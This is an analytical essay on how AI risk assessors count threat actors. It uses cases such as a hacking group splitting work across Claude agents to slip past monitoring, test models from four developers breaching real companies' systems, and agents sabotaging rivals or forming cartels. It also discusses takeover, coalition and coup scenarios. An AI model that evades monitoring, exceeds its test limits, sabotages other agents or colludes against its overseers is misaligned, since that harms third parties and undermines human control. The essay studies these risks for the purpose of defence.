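# Single-actor and multi-actor threat models in AI risk assessment

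## The question, and how to count actors

AI risk assessment means estimating how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, how likely each route to that harm is, and which precautions are worth taking. Companies that build AI models do it before they release one, and government institutes do it on behalf of the public. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) puts the threshold for catastrophic harm at something like several million deaths, or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. The source of such harm might be a person or state that uses AI as a weapon, an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes, or a set of companies whose rivalry makes them careless.

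No assessor has the money to prepare for everything, so each must decide early whether to prepare for one coordinated adversary or several separate ones, which call for different spending. A single adversary with a plan can concentrate everything it has on one weak point, but a defender who discovers the plan or the planner can stop the whole attack. Several unconnected adversaries may each be weaker, but stopping one does not stop the others. Suppose an institute can afford either to study one AI system in depth for a year or to look briefly at ten. In choosing, it guesses how many sources of danger there are and how they are connected, even if nobody writes the guess down.

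### The terms, in a hotel

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what route, and with what means. Suppose a hotel owner uses an AI model rented from a developer to handle bookings and refunds. One threat model might be that a thief with only an email account poses as a guest and collects refunds for stays that never took place.

The thief is an actor, meaning a source of risk that chooses its actions as a unit. An actor can be a person, an organisation, an AI system, or a group that acts on a shared plan. The hotel's owner is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI system acts. Each time a guest opens a chat, the developer's computers start an instance, one running copy of the model. On a busy evening the hotel may have sixty instances running, all from the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). An agent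 is an instance that takes actions with tools, such as one that can issue refunds, send emails and change reservations over many steps, rather than only answer questions about breakfast. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word a little more broadly, for any AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often towards a set goal.

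Now suppose the owner asks the agent to keep guests satisfied, and the agent starts deleting complaints because that raises the satisfaction score. The agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Because no thief is involved, the hotel needs a second threat model, with its own booking agent as the actor.

Chin objects to the phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also avoids the phrase, because it already has a fixed meaning in cybersecurity, and uses "risk modelling" instead. Chin's objection is fair, since a refund system that pays out wrongly because of a software fault does harm that nobody chose. The words "or what" in the definition above leave room for such cases, but an assessor should be ready to record zero hostile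 actors and then look for a cause.

### Why the number depends on what one counts

Suppose ten hotels with separate owners all rent the same model from the same developer, and one night the agents at all ten pay out false refunds. The number of actors is ten if we count principals, one if we count developers or models, and perhaps six hundred if we count instances. If one gang made all the false bookings, a single actor was behind all the losses. If instead the developer sent out a badly worded update and every agent misread it, no one intended the losses.

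The number of principals is the number of parties who would have to agree to switch the agents off. The developer can retrain or withdraw the model, and the number of different models indicates how many different sets of flaws are present. The number of instances measures how much can happen at once. For a threat model, though, the count that matters is the number of units that make choices. Such a unit may exist at any of these levels, or it may be a group acting together that none of these counts captures.

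Published frameworks draw the line between single-actor and multi-actor risks in different places. Chin includes "polarity" among seven dimensions for describing an AI risk. A risk is single-agent when the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of one AI system leads to the harm, and multi-agent when the harm arises from interactions and nobody can trace it to one agent. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as single-agent, reasoning that a malicious person with a capable model has a direct path to harm. This works as a first sorting, but the multi-agent class includes both allies and rivals, which an assessor would treat very differently.

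Reid and colleagues classify agents by governance, separating those that a single organisation configures and deploys from those that separate organisations run, possibly with conflicting objectives. Their analysis covers only agents under one organisation, and even for these they warn that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". In one of the failures they list, agents with the same owner each pursue a sensible objective and together produce a bad result. Counting principals is therefore not enough to predict how agents will behave towards one another.

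### Four relations between actors

Besides the number, then, an assessor needs to know how the actors bear on one another. Four relations cover most of the ground.

Actors coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another in pursuit of a shared plan, as thieves do when they divide the ten hotels among themselves by telephone. An assessor can identify coordination by asking whether the actors communicate and whether they share a plan. The definitions overlap slightly, since a group that acts on a shared plan already counts as one actor. The difference is one of degree. It makes sense to count one actor where a single decision redirects everybody. If partners cooperate but each could leave with the takings, it is better to count several and record that they coordinate. Either choice is defensible, provided the assessor says which one they made.

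Actors compete when their aims conflict, and this can happen even between copies of one model. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put several Claude agents to work on one shared body of code with slightly different goals, such as converting it into different programming languages. The agents tried to stop and shut down one another, and the conflict often escalated to sabotage. Competing agents can also coordinate. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run rival businesses, Claude agents threatened rivals and also formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to particular parts of their training, and the behaviour disappeared when it trained a later model, Opus 4.8, without them. Agents that an assessor counts as rivals may therefore later work together.

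Common cause means that one event or shared flaw makes several actors fail together without any communication between them, as with the ten hotels that misread the same update. Reid and colleagues call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models break down on the same inputs. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds a version caused by the agents' environment, in which many agents work in the same code repository or visit the same popular website and some feature of it makes them all misbehave at once. He considers such failures less dangerous than deliberate, coordinated scheming by AI systems, but thinks that AI companies and outside assessors still underestimate them.

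Two actors are independent if one's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. A thief in one hotel and a dishonest clerk in another are nearly independent if the hotels are in different countries and use different software.

Four questions help to tell these relations apart. Do the actors communicate? Do they share a plan? Would removing one change what the others do? Do their aims conflict? For coordinating actors, the answer to the first three is normally yes. Competitors have conflicting aims and no shared plan, and removing one changes what the others do, usually by giving them more freedom to act.

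However, the answers can be identical for common cause and independence: no communication, no plan, no effect from removing one, and no conflict. Ten hotels that lose money on the same night because of one faulty update can give the same answers as ten hotels robbed by ten unrelated thieves. To tell these cases apart, an assessor has to ask a fifth question: would removing something further back, such as a supplier, a model or a shared instruction, have spared all of them? Independence is the hardest of the four to establish because an assessor can claim it only after searching for such a shared cause and failing to find one.

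Some cases fall between the categories. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had exceeded the limits of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Among other things, the model used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public view. Nobody has reported messages or a common plan between the two agents, and they were not in conflict. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol would have acted differently without the other agent. This one-way dependence falls short of coordination, but an assessor would have been wrong to treat the two agents as independent.

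### GTG-1002: many instances, one actor

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude to carry out an espionage campaign. According to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*, Anthropic described the hackers as Chinese and state-sponsored and said they had targeted about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. The hackers got into a few of them. According to Anderson, the group had Claude divide the campaign into small tasks and then had other Claude agents carry them out.

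The agents communicated, at least in the sense that one agent divided the work and passed it down to the others. There was also a plan, which the people in the group knew in full, though an agent busy with one small task probably never had all of it. The removal test is the most informative because its result depends on whether an agent or the whole group is removed. Removing one agent would presumably have changed little, since the group could have started another from the same model, but removing the group would have ended the campaign. Anderson does not suggest that the agents worked against one another.

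The case involved one principal, one developer, one family of models, many instances and about 30 targets. In a threat model, this counts as one actor, the principal, because the hostile aim was the principal's and the agents were doing what it asked. Anthropic, which developed the model, had no part in the plan and made it public.

The number of instances still matters. It belongs under "means" in the threat model because it affects how much a small group could attempt at once. It also affects what a defender can see. Anderson reports that Anthropic's monitoring failed when the hackers spread harmful work across the agents, and he takes this as evidence that a group of agents can lack safety properties that each member has. Defenders therefore have reason to monitor the agents as a group, even when the threat model counts only one actor.

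It is sensible to count the state-sponsored group as one actor unless evidence of separate teams emerges, and neither of the two accounts above contains any. The count is open to dispute because the group consists of several people and has a sponsor behind it. If the sponsor had set up two teams that never spoke to each other, an assessor would have had to count two actors, then ask whether the sponsor was still directing both (coordination) or had only equipped them and left them to act on their own (closer to common cause).

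### Four developers and one contractor

In 2026, models from four competing developers each entered the computer systems of outside companies during tests. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August, Meta a few days later and Google on 18 September. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides secret information in a simulated network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. All four developers had hired the same security company, Irregular, which builds and runs such simulations. Whether an assessor should count four separate warnings depends on Irregular's role, and the companies' own statements are the best evidence of that.

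The fullest of them is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. All six took place inside Irregular's test environment or while Claude was interacting with it. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

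Apart from the open connection, the three incidents have less in common. The first accounted for four of the six runs. Its fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain, and the model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real domain. In the second, which used another fictional scenario, a different model, Mythos 5, uploaded harmful code to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, searched the internet for alternatives and broke into a company's application. Anthropic says that each incident belonged to a different scenario.

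The contractor's account seems to conflict with this. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that every disclosure after 30 July concerns the same underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario", the one with the duplicated company name. That describes Anthropic's first incident but not the other two. However, Irregular adds that it is writing mainly about the first incident, and it blames internet access controls for "most of the issues" it found, so the two accounts are probably compatible if we distinguish two faults. Anthropic says all three of its breaches involved the open internet connection, whereas the duplicated name explains only the first.

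OpenAI's case shows both. OpenAI says its models, also told to expect no internet access, exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Irregular had also told OpenAI about related incidents at other companies "from the same testing environment".

Google's three breaches happened in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes the company's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, on working with its testing partner to change the process, and reports Irregular's confirmation that the same security issues caused the other developers' incidents. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* describes how the breaches happened. In one, Google's model, Gemini, entered the systems of a real company that shared the fictional company's name. In the other two, web searches for that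 name led Gemini to other firms' login details. All three breaches therefore resulted from the shared name as well as the internet connection. The two companies' accounts differ slightly. Irregular mentions one instance of a model straying to a similarly named site and finding public credentials, whereas Google describes two breaches that used such credentials.

Meta's case is the least documented. Meta said in a statement carried by The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given its model internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular told NPR (2026) that the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's, but Meta would not say more about what its model did. The other details come from unnamed people who spoke to Mann for *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another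 Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. They identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, and one of them said it had made changes inside the company's systems. The open connection is therefore well supported for Meta, but the evidence for the duplicated name is Irregular's general assurance. The Record noted that Irregular's post added nothing to the earlier disclosures and did not say how many incidents there had been in total.

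By these tests, the four developers' models count as separate actors whose breaches had a common cause. No company reports that a model from one developer exchanged messages with a model from another during these runs, and none suggests a shared plan. The developers are commercial rivals, but their models were not set against each other. Removing Gemini from the schedule in May would not have changed what Muse Spark did, as far as anyone has said, whereas closing the internet connection would have prevented all the breaches.

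The underlying cause is harder to establish. Meta's wording attributes it to the contractor. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding on both sides and says that either could have caught the problem by checking the connection or reading the logs. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically use the internet. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributed the breaches to the whole industry's testing norms. If the flaw was Irregular's alone, repairing that company's systems would remove it, but if the industry's norms are too loose, the problem would recur at the next contractor.

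There is some evidence for each reading. Every breach that Anthropic found in its 141,006 runs involved Irregular's environment, which points to the contractor, although Anthropic does not say how many of those runs used that environment. But the UK institute got a similar result with a different setup, in which Irregular had no reported role. The institute's staff had opened the internet connection on purpose and had not told the agents which uses were allowed. OpenAI counts 19 events in that test in which models overstepped the limits, two by its own model and 17 by another company's. On balance, the open connection at Irregular looks like the immediate cause of the four disclosures, and vague agreements about internet access look like a broader weakness that other testers share.

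Actors that share a cause can still behave differently. Anthropic's three models faced much the same opening but diverged once there were signs that the target was real. Opus 4.7 identified the system as real in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, while the research model concluded that the target was real and stopped. According to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Adkins told AFP that Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts a Gemini that stopped with a Claude that did not, which holds for Opus 4.7 but overlooks the research model. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled incidents are too few to conclude which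 models behave better.

Google says its cases were not misalignment. Anthropic calls its own closer to an operational failure and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Both companies have an obvious interest in that answer, but it is consistent with the definition of misalignment, since the models were pursuing the flag their testers had told them to capture, only in the wrong place. The answer fits Mythos 5 least well, because Anthropic concedes that the model's persistence in getting its code published was "short of ideal behavior".

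How to count these cases depends on the claim they are used to support. The four disclosures count as little more than one piece of evidence about how often test environments leak, because a single arrangement produced them all. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but even a rare fault will show up at several developers if each runs thousands of tests through the same flawed setup. The disclosures do count separately if the claim is about what current models can do with an open connection, since models from all four developers took advantage of one. Irregular also says that most leading models could easily exploit the real site. ETV Bharat mentions a fourth incident that Anthropic reported later, but doesn't say whether Irregular ran the test, so the incident belongs in neither count until someone establishes that.

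| Relation | How to recognise it | What it implies for an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The actors communicate and share a plan; removing the planner changes what all of them do | Plan for one actor with the group's combined means, and look for the planner and the links between members |
| Common cause | No communication or plan, but removing one thing further back would have spared all of them | Find and repair the shared flaw; do not count the failures as separate evidence of how common that flaw is |
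| Independence | No link between the actors, and a search for a shared cause finds nothing | Give each actor its own safeguards, since stopping one does nothing about the rest |
| Competition | The actors' aims conflict, and removing one changes what its rivals do | Ask who gains when one actor is stopped, what harm the conflict does to bystanders, and whether the rivals could join forces |

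## The case for planning around one coordinated source

Much of the older literature on catastrophic AI risk assumes that the danger will come from one source. An assessor who looked only at the 2026 incidents, in which models from four developers with no common plan broke into outside systems, might expect several sources instead. The case for assuming one source rests on four premises. First, one project or AI system could get so far ahead that all the others together could not stop it. Second, copies of a single model may share an aim, however many are running. Third, different models might strike a deal with one another more easily than with people. Fourth, one coordinated adversary is the hardest to defend against, so a defender who is prepared for it is also prepared for anything weaker.

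The first three premises are predictions, and the last is a rule for planning when nobody knows which predictions will come true. People who doubt the predictions therefore often still accept the conclusion. The predictions can also partly substitute for one another. A single source requires a bargain between different projects' models unless one project pulls far ahead, in which case only the copies of its own model matter.

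### One project pulls ahead

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He sees benefits in this, such as an end to arms races. He also sees a danger, because people under a bad singleton could not emigrate or get help from neighbouring states, as people can when a single state goes bad.

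A singleton is an outcome, and a decisive strategic advantage is the means of reaching it. Bostrom used the second term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes a definition of it as an actor's lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor may have such an advantage and never use it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to the atomic bomb in the years when only America had it, and notes that America chose not to strike. Even that monopoly may not have been decisive. A participant in the online reading group on Bostrom's book that Katja Grace led (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014) pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would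 probably have survived the loss of a few cities.

Bostrom's reason for expecting such a lead from AI is the speed at which a system might improve. In the book he writes the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making an AI system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, the important moment is a crossover after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself. From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom also expects recalcitrance to fall, and he concludes that a fast or medium rise is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one. If the rise takes days and the nearest competitor is six months behind, the leader's rise will be over before the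 competitor's begins. If it takes decades, the competitor has time to copy. The same summary calls Bostrom's argument one of the most controversial in the book, and its writer does not think it holds.

Critics expect something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many projects improve together, trade with and steal from one another, and form alliances against whoever is in front. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in Grace's reading group that size alone makes a takeover by a small team implausible. A team with a billion-dollar budget that somehow became 10,000 times more productive would do ten trillion dollars' worth of work, which Christiano called a modest fraction of world output. With a 1,000-fold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if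 the change took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast of a change like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project would still have at least a 30 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier, because its warships or aircraft would have made the older ones useless. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as large an advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and technology companies often have leads of that length. The leader would not have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, because it could use all the public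 discoveries as well as its own secret ones. Spying and leaks would not speed up to match, since they depend on people.

Kokotajlo later acknowledged a mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he says he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year and the leading project has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If progress then becomes ten times faster, its rivals make 1,000 discoveries a year and can match those 300 in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret discoveries.

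The leader's stock of secret discoveries would grow too. If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead. But if nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which its rivals can also read, that lead shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that the lead would probably last. He still thought that leads of that length were common, and that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research would probably have a long enough one. He added that he had imagined AI systems gaining control of a company, which would then gain control of the American government through lobbying and similar means rather than by fighting the United States.

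A country is a more plausible candidate than a company, and Forethought examines whether one could win by economic growth alone. In its simplest model, an economy grows faster the larger it is, and output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero first for whichever economy started largest, so that economy's share of the world total approaches 100 per cent. Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the other three-quarters could band together and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half to begin with, which America and its allies already have.

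Copying is a more serious obstacle. A country behind the frontier can adopt what the leader invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* objected, much as Kokotajlo had, that ideas leak at an ordinary human pace even if the leader is progressing 100 times faster. That objection is reasonable when technology spreads through spying, but weaker when it spreads through sales. Forethought expects American AI companies to compete for customers abroad, and the robots that a German factory builds with their help will be in Germany.

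The first premise is therefore plausible if AI improves very fast. If progress is gradual, the premise also requires years of secrecy despite commercial pressure, and it is more plausible for a state or an alliance than for a laboratory. An assessor who relies on it should state their assumptions about speed and secrecy.

### Many copies, one aim

Bostrom's argument depends on a system far cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length on the risk of AI takeover, instead imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computing power used to train the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including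 reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more machines, so there might eventually be billions of them.

Karnofsky grants that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers, but he expects so large a population to find some way of securing machines that humans could not reach, perhaps with human allies. He admits that the details are speculative. A more important limitation is that he sets aside the question of why AIs would turn against people and assumes that they coordinate, so his arithmetic supports only the claim that the copies would be dangerous if they were united.

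The usual reason for planning around one coordinated source is that copies of a model share the same weights. Every copy has whatever tendencies training produced, so if one copy is misaligned because of its training, presumably they all are. Sotala, in *AI risk model*, suggests that AIs with a single maker might coordinate better than any human organisation, because they would put the group first and might have no individual interests at all. He thinks that if they could also pool everything they knew, many AIs would differ only in degree from one AI with many parts. An assessor could then reasonably count several hundred million instances as one actor.

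But copies with the same weights do not necessarily share an aim, because what a copy does also depends on its instructions and on what it has read since it started. If two copies of one model work for rival hotels, each with orders to fill its own hotel's rooms, their aims conflict even though their weights are identical. The Claude agents that sabotaged one another over a shared codebase were in much the same position. Even an aim that came from training could divide the copies. If each copy aims to keep itself running, rather than the others, they may end up competing for the same machines. Copies can act as one only if their aim survives a change of instructions and concerns the same outcome for all of them. Each must also have some reason to expect the others to join in.

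Someone who believes the premise can reply that the copies follow instructions in their daily work but share a deeper aim, which they would act on when they had the chance. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid doomed attacks on the government until they see an opportunity to rise together. This is coherent, but it makes both quarrels between copies and their good behaviour weak evidence against the premise. An assessor who takes this view should say in advance what observation would count against it.

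### A bargain among different AIs

If several developers instead have equally capable models with different aims, many people expect a balance of power in which no one actor could bring down civilisation. Karnofsky thinks this would give people little protection if the AIs all wanted something other than what humans want and were willing to cooperate. The relevant balance would then be between all the AIs and all the humans. In the comments on Kokotajlo's *Review*, the author describes a similar possibility, in which powerful systems decide that it is time to desert their human overseers and form their own coalition.

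An AI might find another AI easier to deal with than a person, possibly because AIs could make promises that others can check. Forethought raises this idea for countries, which might use AI to commit themselves credibly to staying in an alliance. Two programs that could examine each other's workings might also make credible commitments, whereas neither could examine a human mind. They could also negotiate faster than people could follow. But an AI whose developer can retrain it next week is in a poor position to promise anything, and humans have something valuable to offer because they control the electricity. Nobody can settle the matter by argument, and rival AIs might restrain one another instead.

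### Preparing for the strongest adversary

Designers of locks and codes usually assume an attacker who knows the design, has plenty of time and money, and will look for the weakest point. They don't have to guess who will attack, because a strong attacker can do anything a weak one can, so a defence that stops everything the strong attacker could do must also stop the weak one. For AI, the strong attacker is a capable system, or a population of copies with one plan, and the weak ones are criminals, careless companies and less able models.

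Some safeguards block a route for every actor, whatever their aims and however many there are. If the testers at Irregular had closed the internet connection, they would have stopped a model that was scheming to escape as surely as one that had mistaken a real company for a fictional one.

Most defenders, however, cannot afford to close every route, so they predict which one the strong adversary would choose and spend their money there. The logic then no longer holds, because weak attackers may use a route that the strong one would have ignored. For example, suppose a hotel chain expects a skilled gang to target its main bank account and spends its whole security budget protecting that account. Meanwhile, 400 guests who don't know each other separately discover that the booking agent gives refunds without asking for a receipt. The gang would have ignored the refunds because they are small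 and likely to draw attention, but the guests don't care about attention, and together they take more than the chain can afford to lose.

Catching one guest does not help an investigator find the next, and an investigator who could have dealt with the gang may not have time for 400 separate complaints. Watching only the leading AI project has a similar problem. Sotala observes that as the number of projects grows, it becomes more likely that at least one will fail to contain its AI, even if none of them is reckless. "Hardest" can therefore mean more than one thing. A single capable planner is hardest to outwit, but many unconnected attackers can be harder to keep up with. The fourth premise is sound for safeguards that close a route to everyone, but unreliable for safeguards that depend on guessing what one adversary will do.

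### When the single actor is a person

A small group of people could also be the coordinated source. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assess the risk that such a group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials most likely to try, and they think it could happen even in an established democracy. Every ruler now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but a ruler who could replace them with AI would no longer need their consent.

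The authors describe three ways AI raises the risk of a coup. A leader could openly staff a government or an army with systems that obey only that leader. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public, and those systems could pass it on to the next generation of AI they help design. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, develop weapons and break into computers. None of this requires control of the whole army. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, because those few could keep the other forces from intervening.

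This version needs less of the earlier argument. Its first premise requires only that the group have an advantage inside one country for as long as the coup lasts, which has happened many times without AI. The copies do not need to develop a common aim, because they obey a leader who gives them one, and different AIs do not need to bargain with each other. However, unlike the misaligned version, this one requires the AI to do what the leader wants. It also still depends on unequal access, and the authors consider the danger greatest where one project is well ahead of its competitors.

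Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the two threat models "pretty similar" and recommend many of the same protections for both, including audits of what a model is loyal to, openness about its abilities, monitoring, and security against insiders. This overlap supports the fourth premise, except that the head of the company, who helps defend against a misaligned AI, may be the person attempting a coup. A monitoring system that the chief executive can switch off may therefore work against a misaligned AI but fail against a coup. The three writers accept that a powerful leader might remove many of the protections, though they think one person could not remove some of them, such as government oversight.

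The two versions can also merge. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup leader would have to trust the AI almost completely, because most people would oppose the plan and so could not help supervise the AI. A misaligned system could then take power for itself, perhaps while the leader still believed the coup had worked. The commenter considers it partly a matter of definition whether this is a human or an AI takeover. For practical purposes, an assessor can treat the leader as the actor if the AI would stop when the leader told it to, and otherwise treat the AI as the actor and the leader as one of its resources.

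### What a single-actor threat model must specify

"A powerful AI takes over" is too vague to plan against. A usable threat model defines the actor precisely enough to show who or what belongs to it. The actor might be the head of a particular kind of project together with the AI staff who answer to that person, or all the running copies of one model. The threat model should also explain why it treats the actor's members as a unit, since that assumption is the most likely to be wrong.

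Knowing the actor's aim helps the assessor rule out some scenarios. Someone who wants to govern a country has reason to keep its cities standing, whereas a misaligned AI might not. If nobody knows what a misaligned system would ultimately want, the assessor can write down an intermediate aim, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, and state that the ultimate aim is unknown.

Resources include the number of copies, the computing power to run them, the lead over competitors and any outside help. Outside help is easy to leave out. In Grace's reading group, one participant cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as a case of a few hundred men with better technology defeating millions. Others replied that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards and that European diseases had killed many of their opponents. An assessor who counted only the Spaniards would have badly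 misjudged what they could do.

A threat model should list the steps to catastrophe in order and state what each one requires. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate theirs with a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, who runs a national AI project. He gradually replaces its human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then orders those systems to make all their successors secretly loyal to him. The successors pass their security tests, and the armed forces adopt them. When the President moves towards a conflict abroad, Reeves has military robots surround the White House.

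With the steps laid out, an assessor can look for the one that is easiest to block. In Reeves's case it is probably the first. While human researchers still work on the project, a rule that no one person may direct its AI staff unobserved would be a small burden, and those researchers could report a breach. By the third step, testers would have to find a hidden loyalty in systems more advanced than their own tools, which the authors warn could be very difficult. Karnofsky's scenario also has an early weak point. Until the copies have machines that people cannot switch off, most of them run in a few known places, so a defender would have only those places to shut down.

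## The case for planning around several independent sources

A defender can shut down a dangerous AI that runs in only a few places, but can't do the same when the danger comes from thousands of users or from a market that nobody is in charge of. People who plan for several sources expect power to stay divided. The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, counts an actor as dominant only if it could do as it liked even with the rest of the world united against it. By that standard, the world has always been multipolar. Even just after the Cold War, other countries and companies could check the United States.

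Divided power can lead to catastrophe in at least four ways. Many people may misuse AI independently, developers may cut safety to win a race, AI systems with different aims may clash, and smaller harms may build up until society can no longer recover. A defence against one of these may do nothing about the others, so a threat model that lists only "many actors" is too vague.

### Many malicious users

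A model that anyone can rent gives non-experts some of an expert's skill. Nearly all of them will use it harmlessly, but the few who want to do damage can act without knowing about one another.

Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. He cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. He worries that an AI model's advice could enable a group to make a biological weapon it otherwise couldn't. In February 2025, he judged that existing models probably did not add much to this risk, but that later ones might. He also points out that pathogens have leaked even from highly secure laboratories. If more groups held them, there would be more accidents, which could start outbreaks.

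How total harm grows with the number of successful attacks depends on the type of attack. Safeguards that halve the number of successful phishing emails roughly halve the losses. With a contagious disease, the first release may do most of the damage, in which case the total depends mainly on whether anyone succeeds at all. Chin classifies this kind of misuse as single-agent, which fits any one attack, but an assessor has to plan for everyone who might attempt one.

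### A race between developers

Developers who intend no harm can still endanger everyone if caution slows them down and the first to finish gets the reward. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this situation.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score builds the first AI, where

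score = c − s

The AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When µ is large, a team that drops its precautions gains little on its rivals.

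The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper describes this as close to the state of AI research at the time, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is d × s × e/µ. The cost is an extra risk, d, that its own AI will fail, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

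s = µ / (e × n)

or total safety if the right-hand side is more than 1.

Extra teams add danger because they reduce the downside of cutting safety for each team without changing the gain. The downside falls because a team with many rivals will probably not be the one whose AI goes wrong.

Information makes things worse. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones take more care. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team's safety depends on its lead over the second: s = lead / e, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a rival close behind then takes the greatest risks. With enmity at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

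| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
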